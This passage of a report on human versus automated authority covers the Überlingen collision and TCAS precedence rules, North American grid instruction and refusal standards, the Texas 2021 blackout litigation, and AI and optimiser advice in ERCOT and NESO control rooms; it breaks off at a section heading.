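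| 29 | | Repeats his instruction | The Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | Advise the Boeing to descend faster | | The Boeing does so |
| 13 | | Does not hear the Boeing's message | The Boeing reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | Advise the Tupolev to climb faster | | The Tupolev keeps descending |
| 0 | | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's second message cut the discussion short. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The order of the instructions, which arrived seven seconds apart, may have mattered more than any settled view the crew held about which had priority.

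The controller worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air-navigation company, which also handled this part of German airspace. He was covering two desks with separate radio frequencies while his colleague rested, an arrangement that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode that lacked the visual conflict warning, and had disconnected the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and called Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

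TCAS sent nothing to the ground, so the controller did not know about either advisory. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had turned to a delayed Airbus at the other desk, believing he had solved the problem. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and a call from the Airbus drowned out part of the message.

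The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height from them at night. The controller also told them that the Boeing was ahead to their right when it was to their left. The BFU could not establish whether the Boeing's pilots noticed on their display that the Tupolev was descending too.

TCAS can reverse its advice if a crew does the opposite of what it advised. But to prevent frequent reversals, the rule required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other and never met this condition. Engineers later revised the reversal logic in version 7.1.

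Either the controller's order or the TCAS instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have done so if the Boeing had not also descended on a TCAS instruction. If both crews had followed TCAS after a five-second delay, each at the standard 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have moved apart at 50 feet per second for 31 seconds, or by about 1,500 feet. They collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

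### Why the rules left the conflict open

Before the accident, pilots could find support for either choice:

- The rules of the air issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, allowed a pilot to manoeuvre on an advisory but did not make clear that the pilot must.
- ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict.
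- An ICAO annex warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The BFU thought this clear but badly placed, because the annex mainly contains technical specifications.
- The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could imply that the controller came first. The same guide told pilots to follow an advisory that was inconsistent with the controller's clearance.
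- The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions. On another page it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory.

In 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, advised pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow the cockpit system's advisory over the controller's instruction. But this was only guidance, and neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the two operators were based, belonged to the group.

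The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied the system and passed a test on it, but their company had no suitable simulator, and its pilots had never faced a real advisory.

In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided over Japan, and 100 people were injured. ICAO later identified the same factors in both events: a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory, and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory.

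### The precedence rule

ICAO (2002) wrote to its member states on 30 August, asking for urgent action and repeating that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. In October the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey advisories whether a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after them.

*ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, reproduces the current European operating rule. Pilots must immediately begin the manoeuvre that the advisory indicates, "even if this is in conflict with the vertical element of an ATC instruction", unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The duty to obey in North American power grids has a similar exception. Even when pilots cannot safely follow the advisory, they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO also requires pilots to tell the controller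 when an advisory makes them depart from an instruction, since the controller may not know that the two conflict.

A second provision, rule 15.7.3.3 of ICAO's air traffic management procedures, deals with the controller. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an advisory, or a pilot reports an advisory, the controller "ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between that aircraft and any others the manoeuvre directly affects, according to the text in SKYbrary's *ATCO Actions in Case of Loss of Separation*. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", but should still pass on information about other traffic.

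Responsibility returns to the controller when they acknowledge the crew's report that the aircraft has resumed its clearance. If the crew instead reports that they are returning to the clearance, and the controller acknowledges this and issues a different one, responsibility returns when the crew acknowledges the new clearance.

This second provision was mostly in force before the accident, although the earlier wording did not mention a pilot's report as a separate trigger. Read literally, it ended the controller's responsibility for separating the Boeing from the Tupolev when the Boeing began to follow its advisory, more than half a minute before the collision. He did not know this, and he repeated an instruction that made the situation worse. A transfer of responsibility protects nobody if the person losing it does not know. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send their advisories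 to controllers automatically, so that controllers would receive them even when the radio frequency was busy.

It is also unclear whether "responsible" refers to a task or to legal liability. ICAO's manual on these systems tells instructors to stress that using them does not change the respective responsibilities of pilots and controllers.

### Who answered for the collision

The BFU found two immediate causes, that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also cited the inconsistent rules for TCAS and Skyguide's failure to keep its night desks staffed as systemic causes. These findings do not assign blame or liability, because German law bars such an investigation from doing so. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen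 collision avoids criticism*.

The criminal case focused on the organisation around the controller. On 4 September 2007 a district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The controller on duty never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children died in the collision had killed him at his home in February 2004. At least one bereaved relative thus blamed the controller personally for a failure that the BFU traced largely to management and rules.

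Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued the German government. On 27 July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz held that Germany was liable because it had no valid legal basis for handing control of its airspace to a Swiss company. Under this ruling, a state that delegated air traffic control informally could still be liable for the provider's failures. The government appealed, and the parties settled in 2013, before a higher court had ruled on the point.

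Here too, each forum could do only part of what Bovens expects. The investigators examined the whole system but could not punish anyone. The criminal court could punish individuals, but it had no power over how ICAO drafted its rules. No one faced a criminal penalty for the contradictory rules, although the BFU counted them among the causes.

### ACAS X: computing the advice

ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS II, gives pilots the same kinds of advisories but computes them differently. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In 2018, US and European standards bodies published a joint standard for the version used on large aircraft.

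In TCAS, engineers wrote the conditions by hand, such as the 100-foot condition for a reversal. In ACAS X, they specify costs and probabilities instead. A near collision has a very high cost, an alert a much lower one. The probabilities describe how each aircraft may move next and how soon a pilot is likely to respond. A computer then finds the cheapest advice for every situation by dynamic programming, which starts from the end of an encounter and works backwards:

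V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here *s* is the present situation, including the height difference, the vertical speeds, the time left and any advisory already in force. The action *a* is a possible advisory or no advisory, and *c* is its immediate cost. *P* is the probability that each situation *s′* comes next, and *V* is the expected total cost if the system gives the best advice from then on.

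Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision counts as 10,000 units of harm and an alert as 10. If nobody acts, the chance of collision is 1%. An alert now cuts it to 0.1%, so the expected harm of alerting now is 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 90% chance that the aircraft diverge and a 10% chance that the danger becomes serious. In the serious case, an alert leaves a 1% chance of collision, and the expected harm is 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 110. The expected harm of waiting is therefore 0.1 × 110 = 11, so the system should wait. If a late alert left a 3% chance of collision, the expected harm of waiting would be 31 and the system should alert at once.

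Engineers run these calculations in advance and store the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the situation, allowing for sensor error, and looks up the advice with the best score. It does not learn while flying, so testers can run the finished table through many simulated encounters. Pilots may find a particular advisory harder to explain than one from TCAS, but they have the same duty to follow it.

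### How often pilots follow advisories

Pilots comply less often than the strict wording of the rule suggests. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, studied a sample of more than 800 flights (Fortune, 2015). About 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, and the rate rose to 36% for follow-up alarms.

A later EUROCONTROL study of radar recordings from core European airspace (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that pilots often did not fly advisories correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of controllers (IFATCA), reports that pilots correctly followed only 38% of advisories over a 12-month period, and that aircraft moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, FlightGlobal reported that compliance never exceeded 30% and that opposite reactions reached 22%. The 34% and 22% figures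 probably cover different sets of advisories.

About half the pilots whom TCAS told to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical speed, but radar data cannot show why. They may have hesitated or used poor technique rather than decided to overrule the system. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not examine the reasons, and EUROCONTROL conceded that it was not well placed to determine directly whether safety had suffered.

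Compliance rates also depend on how compliance is measured. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a Georgia Tech experiment in which pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automatic responses by the aircraft increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus nevertheless fitted its A380 and A350 with automatic responses, partly because it worried that pilots would react slowly or wrongly.

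In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, even with imperfect compliance. They add that better compliance would reduce the risk further.

### Would the rule work for other systems?

The case for obeying TCAS depends on features that many AI systems lack. TCAS handles one danger for less than a minute, with fresher altitude data than the controller has. It issues no resolution advisories close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal, and ground-proximity warnings take priority over it. It also coordinates the two aircraft, so a pilot who departs from its advisory may undo the other pilot's correct response.

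For a system with more varied errors, the choice of whom to obey should depend mainly on whether the human or the machine is more often right when they disagree. Suppose each must choose between two options, the machine errs 1% of the time, the human errs 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The machine alone is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases, and the human alone in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. The machine is right in about 84% of disagreements, which favours a fixed rule of obeying it.

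Suppose smoke obscures the machine's sensors and its error rate rises to 20%. Only the machine is right in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases, and only the human is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%, so the machine is right in about 17% of disagreements. A rule that always favoured the machine would then usually pick the wrong side. If the human relied on the machine's display, the human's errors would no longer be independent of the machine's, and both might make the same mistake.

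A fixed rule for AI systems should therefore specify the kind of conflict it covers and the conditions under which one side prevails. A driverless car braking to avoid a pedestrian resembles TCAS because it has to act within about a second, which leaves a remote assistant no time to judge the situation better. The case is different when a car is about to drive past a fire crew, because a firefighter can see the hose across the road and has time to stop the car.

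## North American power grids: central instructions and local refusals

Written rules for power grids in the United States and much of Canada require a local utility to follow a central control room's instructions unless one of a few listed grounds applies, in which case the utility must report that it cannot comply. Pilots have a similar duty to follow TCAS, an automated collision-avoidance system, but on the grid people both give and receive the instructions. The grid rules were not designed around AI, but they matter here because software has started to advise control-room staff.

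Power grids need strong central control because generation has to match consumption from second to second. If consumption exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and if it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. That deepens the shortage and can black out the entire grid. When no spare generation is left, utilities have to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the supply running for the rest.

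### From reliability coordinator to local utility

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Two of these standards, *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) and *TOP-001-6*, establish most of the chain of command.

| Organisation | What it does | Whose instructions it must follow |
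|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Oversees a wide area containing the other organisations | Nobody's, under these two standards |
| Balancing authority | Matches generation to consumption in its area | The reliability coordinator and its transmission operators |
| Transmission operator | Runs the high-voltage network in its area | The reliability coordinator and its balancing authority |
| Generator operator | Runs power stations | All three of the above |
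| Distribution provider | Runs the local wires to homes and businesses | The same three |

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, is both reliability coordinator and balancing authority. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, includes a diagram of the same hierarchy, running from NERC down to distribution providers, and lists "deference to expertise" among the principles of reliable operation. Under the standards, local expertise prevails over an instruction from a higher organisation only where there are grounds for refusal.

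As the table shows, a balancing authority and its transmission operator must each obey the other's instructions. TOP-001-6 does not specify whose instruction prevails if the two conflict. The reliability coordinator could decide, since both must obey it, but the chain of authority cannot resolve the conflict if the coordinator is unavailable.

When organisations calculate different limits for how much power the same equipment can safely carry, TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operator to use the most restrictive limit, whoever calculated it. This avoids an argument during an emergency about whose engineers are right, but it sometimes means the network carries less power than it safely could.

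### When a utility may refuse

Under both standards, the recipient of an operating instruction must comply unless the action "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. For example, a jammed switch could make an action physically impossible, and pushing a transformer past its rated limit might violate an equipment requirement.

A rationale note in NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3 — Transmission Operations* (2015), a draft of an earlier version, explains that the first ground is there because a transmission operator may ask for something impossible if it lacks knowledge of the system involved. The same argument supports the local authority of the police officer at the junction, but NERC gives it much less scope. On this ground, a utility may refuse an instruction it knows cannot work, but not one it merely thinks is a bad idea.

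A utility cannot refuse an instruction because of expense, local anger, or a belief that the central operator has misread the situation. Harm to customers is a valid ground only if causing it would breach an existing requirement. A utility that refuses must be able to produce a copy of the requirement it relied on, so a dispatcher who sees a danger that no rule covers has no valid ground. A looser test, such as "serious local harm", would seem less harsh, but nearly every utility could meet it in nearly every blackout.

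The duty also applies outside emergencies. NERC replaced the earlier term "reliability directive" with "operating instruction" because FERC said that directives "should be mandatory at all times, and not just during emergencies". FERC gave the example of a decision to change or maintain the state of one element of the network, which affects everyone else connected to it.

#### Reporting a refusal

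A utility that cannot comply must inform the organisation that gave the instruction. Neither standard sets a deadline in minutes, but IRO-001-4 defines the violation as failing to inform the coordinator "upon recognition" of the inability, which suggests that the utility must call as soon as it knows. A grid operator who has not heard about a refusal could be misled as badly as the controller at Überlingen was, and count on a cut in consumption that never happens.

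Communication can fail in an emergency, as it did in San Francisco and Zurich, and TOP-001-6 contains several precautions against this:

- Transmission operators and balancing authorities must have redundant data links with separate routes, and test them at least every 90 days. If a test fails, they must begin restoring the backup within two hours.
- They must tell the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours about planned outages of monitoring, control and communication equipment, and about unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more.
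- The operators on duty must have the authority to approve planned outages of that equipment.

Utilities can use logs, voice recordings and transcripts to show that they complied with an instruction or reported a problem. Under IRO-001-4 they must keep voice recordings for 90 days and documents for 12 months, unless the enforcement body asks for longer. NERC or one of its regional bodies can then examine the case, and so acts as a forum in Bovens's sense. IRO-001-4 starts every unjustified refusal in the same severity category, "severe", whether the instruction was minor or crucial.

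### Sharing out a 200 MW shortage

Suppose a grid is 200 megawatts (MW) short, and the central operator divides the cut equally among ten districts, so each must shed 20 MW. If one district refuses, to protect a circuit that supplies a hospital, the other nine must each shed about 22.2 MW. Otherwise 20 MW of the shortage remains.

Utilities usually cut whole circuits. If each circuit carries 10 MW, the nine districts cannot each shed an extra 2.2 MW. Two of them must each cut another full circuit instead, and the central operator has to choose which two and reach them while the frequency falls. If five districts refuse in order to protect their hospitals, the other five must shed 40 MW each, twice their original share.

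Yet the first district probably did not need to refuse. If, for example, it has six circuits of 10 MW and the hospital is on one of them, it can cut any two of the other five and meet its 20 MW in full. The central operator needs a total and has little reason to care which streets lose power. The district knows where the hospital is and can use that knowledge to choose different circuits without passing the burden to the other nine districts.

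Protecting one circuit from a power cut means longer outages for other customers in the same district. If a cut lasts all day and requires two of a district's six circuits to be off at any time, rotating it evenly leaves each circuit off for 8 hours. If the district exempts the hospital's circuit, each of the other five is off for 9.6 hours. If it exempts four circuits, the remaining two are off all day.

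A real conflict arises when the district has no other circuits left to disconnect. Suppose storm damage has disconnected four of its circuits, leaving the hospital's and one other. The district can cut 10 MW, but cutting the full 20 MW would disconnect the hospital. To refuse the remaining 10 MW, it would need a rule that protects hospital supply, and the other nine districts would each have to cut about 1.1 MW more. This partial refusal is far easier to defend than refusing all 20 MW, because the district withholds only what the hospital needs.

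### The Texas blackouts of February 2021

Winter Storm Uri tested this division of labour on a much larger scale in 2021. Texas spent days in single-digit Fahrenheit temperatures (below about −12 °C), and electricity demand reached a record. ERCOT ordered the utilities that run the local wires to shed load to keep the grid from collapsing. The resulting blackouts lasted four days, according to the case summary in the Texas Supreme Court's *In re Oncor Elec. Delivery Co*. HPPR's *Texas Supreme Court ends lawsuits against power generators over 2021 winter storm* (2026) reports that the storm killed 246 people and that some estimates put the damage above $300 billion.

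People at ERCOT ordered the cuts and the utilities complied, so the case involved no AI decisions and no local refusal. It is useful because authority was split as in the example, with ERCOT setting the total cut and the utilities choosing which circuits to disconnect, and because thousands of people then tried to hold somebody accountable for the result.

Some of the cuts made the shortage worse. Cai, Douglas and Ferman (2022) explain in *How Texas' power grid failed in 2021* that electricity and natural gas in Texas depend on each other. Many power stations burn gas, and the equipment that produces and moves the gas needs electricity. Some of that equipment lost power during the storm.

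Suppose each of the ten districts in the invented grid sheds its 20 MW, but one of the circuits they cut feeds a compressor that pumps gas to a 150 MW power station, which then shuts down. The districts have cut consumption by 200 MW and generation by 150 MW, so the grid is still 150 MW short. The district that cut the compressor's circuit followed its instruction but made the shortfall 130 MW worse.

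The case for letting local utilities choose the circuits is weaker here than it was for the hospital. A utility knows its own wires, but it can avoid cutting power to the compressor only if someone has told it what the compressor does. The gas company may be the only party that knows, and it is outside the grid's chain of command. A central operator choosing the circuits would have the same problem. A list of critical gas equipment, agreed before winter, would help whoever decides.

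### Who the courts held responsible

Plaintiffs could sue ERCOT for ordering the power cuts, the utilities for how they carried them out, or the generators for not producing enough electricity. None of the main rulings has required any of these defendants to pay.

| Defendant | Ruling | Ground | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Texas Supreme Court, 2023, by 5 votes to 4 | Sovereign immunity | Immune unless the legislature changes the law |
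| Utilities, for negligence | Fourteenth Court of Appeals, April 2024 | No such duty over emergency cuts | Entitled to dismissal |
| Utilities, for nuisance and gross negligence | Texas Supreme Court, June 2025 | The facts alleged did not support the claims | Claims dismissed, but plaintiffs may plead gross negligence again |
| Generators | First Court of Appeals; Texas Supreme Court ended the appeals in March 2026 | No legal duty to supply homes and businesses during the storm | Suits over |

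#### The grid operator

CPS Energy (San Antonio's municipal utility) and a private energy developer had sued ERCOT. The court threw out their suits because it considered ERCOT a governmental entity, according to OK Energy Today's *ERCOT wins Supreme Court support in lawsuits stemming from 2021 winter storm* (2023). Sovereign immunity largely protects government bodies from civil suits, and the majority extended this protection to ERCOT because it "provides an essential governmental service".

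The four dissenting justices objected that no statute makes ERCOT part of the government, unlike every other body to which the court had granted immunity. They suggested that the legislature could correct the error, as Texas Metro News reported. The dissenters' argument seems stronger on accountability, because the ruling protects an organisation as a public body when no law declares it to be one. But the majority's result has a practical merit, because an operator afraid of being sued might wait too long to order a cut that would save the grid.

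#### The utilities

Plaintiffs filed more than 200 lawsuits against the utilities, and one court in Harris County handled them together. In April 2024, the appeals court held that Texas law imposes no ordinary duty of care in handling emergency interruptions, ensuring enough generation, or warning customers of outages. But the tariff, which is in effect a contract with terms set by state law, still allowed claims for gross negligence and intentional nuisance, according to The Texas Lawbook. By then the utilities were the only remaining defendants and faced a $10 billion claim, according to TCJL, an advocacy group concerned with civil lawsuits.

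The Texas Supreme Court's *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* (2025) decided whether those remaining claims could proceed. Gross negligence requires that the defendant know of an extreme risk and go ahead with "conscious indifference" to it. According to KERA News (2025), Justice Debra Lehrmann wrote that the plaintiffs had alleged nothing to suggest that the utilities were not "doing the best they could in those time-sensitive circumstances".

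The justices who took part ruled unanimously for the utilities, but *Winter Storm Uri Lawsuits Seeking Billions of Dollars Narrowed But Still Alive* (Curriden, 2025) reports that they let the plaintiffs amend their claims and outlined how to do so. To succeed, the plaintiffs would presumably need evidence about particular choices, such as proof that a utility knew a circuit supplied people on life-support equipment and left it off even though it had other circuits it could have rotated. The court's test therefore protects utilities broadly when they obey ERCOT and somewhat less when they choose which circuits to cut. This matches the division of authority, since ERCOT ordered the cuts and the utilities chose the circuits.

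#### The generators

The suits against the generators failed at an earlier step, the question of duty. According to Texas Scorecard, a politically conservative outlet, about 20,000 plaintiffs had sued, and the First Court of Appeals decided that the companies had no legal duty to provide electricity to homes or businesses during the storm. It also reports that several investigations traced the losses to generators that had not prepared their plants for cold weather. Even if that is right, a company is not liable for failing to prepare if it owed the plaintiffs no duty.

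The Texas Supreme Court gave no reasons when it ended the five appeals, and four of its nine justices did not take part. The decision therefore gives little guidance for future cases, although it is final for these plaintiffs. Lee and Webb (2026), in *Texas court tosses winter storm cases against power companies*, describe it as the end of a major effort to hold the state's electricity industry responsible.

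CirclesX, a firm formed to acquire and pursue storm claims, brought a related suit against numerous power providers. The First Court of Appeals dismissed it, Davidson (2026) reports in *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims*. Other consumers argue that gas companies interfered with their electricity contracts by reducing output. Brewer (2026), in *Texas Appeals Court Skeptical Uri Interference Claims Viable*, describes a hearing at which an appeals court sounded doubtful about that argument.

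#### Liability and accountability came apart

Each ruling has a defensible basis, but together they leave bereaved families with almost nobody to sue. This is the problem of many hands that Bovens describes, but arguably worse, because the courts could tell quite well who had contributed what. The parties had different legal protections, and no court was responsible for checking whether the combination left families unable to sue.

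After the storm, the state legislature required generators to prepare better for extreme weather. Sandie Haverlah, president of the Texas Consumer Association, told reporters that lawmakers would have done nothing if they had thought the storm was a one-off. She added that the changes have raised consumers' bills and that generators may not be liable next time without further legislation, according to HPPR. Customers have thus borne most of the harm and paid for some of the prevention.

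### Software that advises the control room

ERCOT now uses machine learning, mainly for prediction. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025) describes tools that forecast how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The forecasts are made two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

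ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most price anomalies came from faulty input data, and the existing rule-based checks sometimes missed a problem for more than six months. These tools can influence decisions to cut power, although none of them carries out the cuts. For example, an operator who expects the batteries to last another two hours may delay a cut.

The paper also suggests that large language models could in future interpret the state of the grid during an emergency, recommend actions "such as load shedding or demand response activation" (paying or asking customers to use less), and help decide which repairs come first. This is appealing because operators have more data than they can read. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and the growing mental burden on operators among the problems that AI might ease.

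However, ERCOT acknowledges that language models have little training data about power systems, lack safety guardrails and do not reliably respect physical principles. It also acknowledges that much of its own data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and that few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools. The paper therefore treats language models as supporting tools that need governance and expert oversight.

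It also attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done, and recommends techniques for doing so. One is counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the model to give another answer. An operator might learn that the software would not have cut a circuit if its data had included the compressor on that circuit. That would help the operator spot the error, but explanation is closer to what Bovens calls transparency than to accountability, which requires someone to answer for the cut.

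#### Human review and the warnings that never appear

Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance with the standards in Texas, takes a similar position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March presentation for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) classes AI as a moderate risk and calls it "not a replacement for engineers or operators". He describes a process in which a model makes a prediction and an operator reviews it before anyone makes a decision.

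One of his demonstrations shows a limit of this arrangement. He trained a model to identify points on a small network where the voltage was at risk, and tested it on 45 points. It missed 5 of the 21 risky points and raised false alarms on 2 of the 24 normal ones, so it classified 38 of the 45 correctly, or 84%.

An operator who reviewed every warning would look at 18 points and could reject the 2 false alarms. The 5 missed points, nearly a quarter of the 21 actually at risk, would never come up for review. Human review can correct wrong recommendations, but it does little about missing ones unless the operator also monitors the network independently. The numbers come from a teaching example with a single snapshot of the network and artificial voltage thresholds, so they don't measure the error rate of commercial tools. The same limit on human review would apply to any tool whose users check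 only its warnings.

#### If software suggested the instruction

The standards create binding duties, but ERCOT's paper and NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations do not. The standards apply to the organisations in the hierarchy, whether a person or a program proposed the action, but not to software providers. If a utility follows bad advice from software and ignores a valid instruction, NERC can take enforcement action against the utility, which then has to rely on its contract with the provider for any recourse.

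The existing grounds for refusal would let a local utility stop some software errors. If a program at the central operator failed to account for a broken switch and a dispatcher passed on its suggestion, the utility could refuse because the action was physically impossible. It could not refuse an instruction that was feasible and lawful but foolish, such as one that placed most of a power cut on a single town for no good reason. The present rule rests on the assumption that an experienced person has considered the instruction before sending it. That assumption would be weaker if dispatchers accepted suggestions without much thought, and the utility would have no way of knowing that they had.

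Neither standard requires the sender to record whether an instruction began as a software recommendation. Adding this to the log would take little effort, and an investigator would need it to distinguish a dispatcher's mistake from a software error. The record might also matter in court. Under the Texas test, an operator who followed plausible advice in an emergency would probably be safe from a claim of gross negligence, but one who knew that the program had failed in similar conditions might not be. No Texas court has ruled on that point in the storm cases, since no AI was involved.

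NERC's most forceful recent step concerns AI in a different role, as a customer. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, another regional body, reports that in May NERC issued a Level 3 alert with seven essential actions on large computing sites. NERC had seen such sites reduce their consumption, or make it swing up and down, within seconds. When a site drops off the grid by itself, that local decision affects everyone else, and dispatchers have no time to issue an instruction that the site could refuse. Grid operators therefore have to settle the response to such fast events in advance, through equipment settings and conditions of connection.

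## Great Britain's control room: counting departures from the cheapest choice

The North American standards set out when a utility must follow an instruction. Figures from Great Britain cover an earlier step, in which the central control room chooses which units to instruct. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans and runs the electricity system, publishes a "skip rate", the share of balancing energy that it bought from a more expensive unit when a cheaper one could have done the job.

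A skip is a departure from the cheapest available option, and it does not prove that an engineer overrode the software. If the software recommended a more expensive unit, an engineer who accepted the recommendation would create a skip, while one who rejected it and chose a cheaper unit would prevent one. The engineers and their software are both part of central control, so a disagreement between them is not a conflict between local and central control. The case shows how an operator can measure discretion and how easily people can misread the result.

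### How engineers dispatch power stations and batteries

NESO makes its last-minute adjustments through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Owners of power stations and batteries state a price for supplying more electricity (an offer) or less (a bid), and engineers accept enough offers and bids to keep supply equal to demand. Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that there were over 200,000 actions in June 2026. That averages between four and five a minute, so engineers cannot consider each one at length.

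They get advice from two programs. The older one, SORT, suggests instructions for one group of units at a time. Since December 2023 NESO has been moving this work to the Open Balancing Platform (OBP), which at first handled only batteries and small units and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. By early 2025 the daily number of instructions to batteries had risen by 1,347%, according to NESO's *Skip rates*.

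Engineers can bypass OBP's optimiser by choosing several units themselves from a list in price order, which NESO (2025) describes as an alternative to the optimiser. This is the clearest human override in the system, and it could well reduce skips. For congested parts of the network, NESO planned that from April 2026 engineers would set the limits and the optimiser would weigh prices and technical data within them, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*.

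The skip figures so far mainly concern people working with conventional optimisation software, because most of the machine learning comes later. Woodhouse (2026) describes Volta, a programme to build a new dispatch system with machine-learning forecasts and optimisers that look several periods ahead.

### From every bid to a skip rate

The consultancy LCP Delta developed the method with NESO in 2024. For each five-minute period, NESO lists all the bids and offers on the market, treating the two separately, and then removes those the engineers could not have used or did not choose on price. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides for the industry, shows the stages and the energy left after each.

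| Stage | What NESO removes | Accepted energy left (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22,600 |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms, which cannot produce more on request | 22,600 |
| 2 | Units that need very long notice or that network limits put out of reach | 12,300 |
| 3 | Actions to protect the network, not to balance energy | 8,900 |
| 4 | Energy available only by reversing an earlier instruction | 8,900 |
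| 5 | Units that need at least 31 minutes' notice, and pumped storage that would have to switch between pumping and generating | 5,000 |
| 6 | Units that provide mandatory frequency response (automatic help in steadying the grid), or that engineers are preparing for it | 3,800 |

NESO then ranks the remaining units by price and marks the cheapest ones that would have met the need. Any marked energy that the engineers did not take counts as skipped. The skip rate is the skipped energy divided by the accepted energy.

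In NESO's illustration, engineers need 5 MWh and eleven units can each supply 1 MWh. The engineers take the cheapest, second, fifth, sixth and ninth units. The five cheapest would have met the need, so the third and fourth count as skipped and the rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. If the third unit was busy providing frequency response, and the engineers took one of the more expensive units only to prepare it for the same service, Stage 6 removes both from the calculation. The rate then falls to 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, even though the engineers made the same choices.

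The headline rate uses stage 5, which excludes more than three-quarters of the energy the control room buys in this market. The exclusions are mostly reasonable, since there is no point blaming an engineer for not using a plant that takes hours to start. But because of them, the "30% skipped" figure does not mean 30% of all balancing decisions.

### What skips cost

Suppose engineers buy 50 MWh from a gas plant at £110 per MWh while the same amount is on offer from a battery at £80. Skipping the battery adds 50 × (£110 − £80) = £1,500 to the cost. If the gas price had been £81, the extra cost would have been £50, but the skip rate would have been the same. A lower skip rate therefore doesn't guarantee a lower bill, as NESO acknowledges.

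A skip can save money. Suppose the battery holds only 50 MWh and cannot recharge before the evening, when the control room will need another 50 MWh and the alternative will cost £150 per MWh. Using the battery now and the alternative later costs £4,000 + £7,500 = £11,500. Buying the gas now and saving the battery for the evening costs £5,500 + £4,000 = £9,500. The second option saves £2,000 but still counts as a skip, because NESO assesses each five-minute period separately.

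NESO estimated that energy skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of what it spent on energy balancing in this market. It calculated this by comparing the actual bill with the bill for the cheapest units at stage 6. The skipped energy at that stage came to about 1,400 GWh. If that figure covers the same year, the average skip cost roughly £25 per MWh.

The true cost is probably lower, since the calculation assumes perfect foresight and lets batteries discharge more often than they might be able to. Limiting each battery to one full cycle a day cuts the figure by about a quarter, according to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reports that the consultancy repeated the calculations and got exactly the same results. However, the consultancy was not asked to check the underlying lists of which units were cheapest,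 and it had designed the original method.

### The battery owners' complaint

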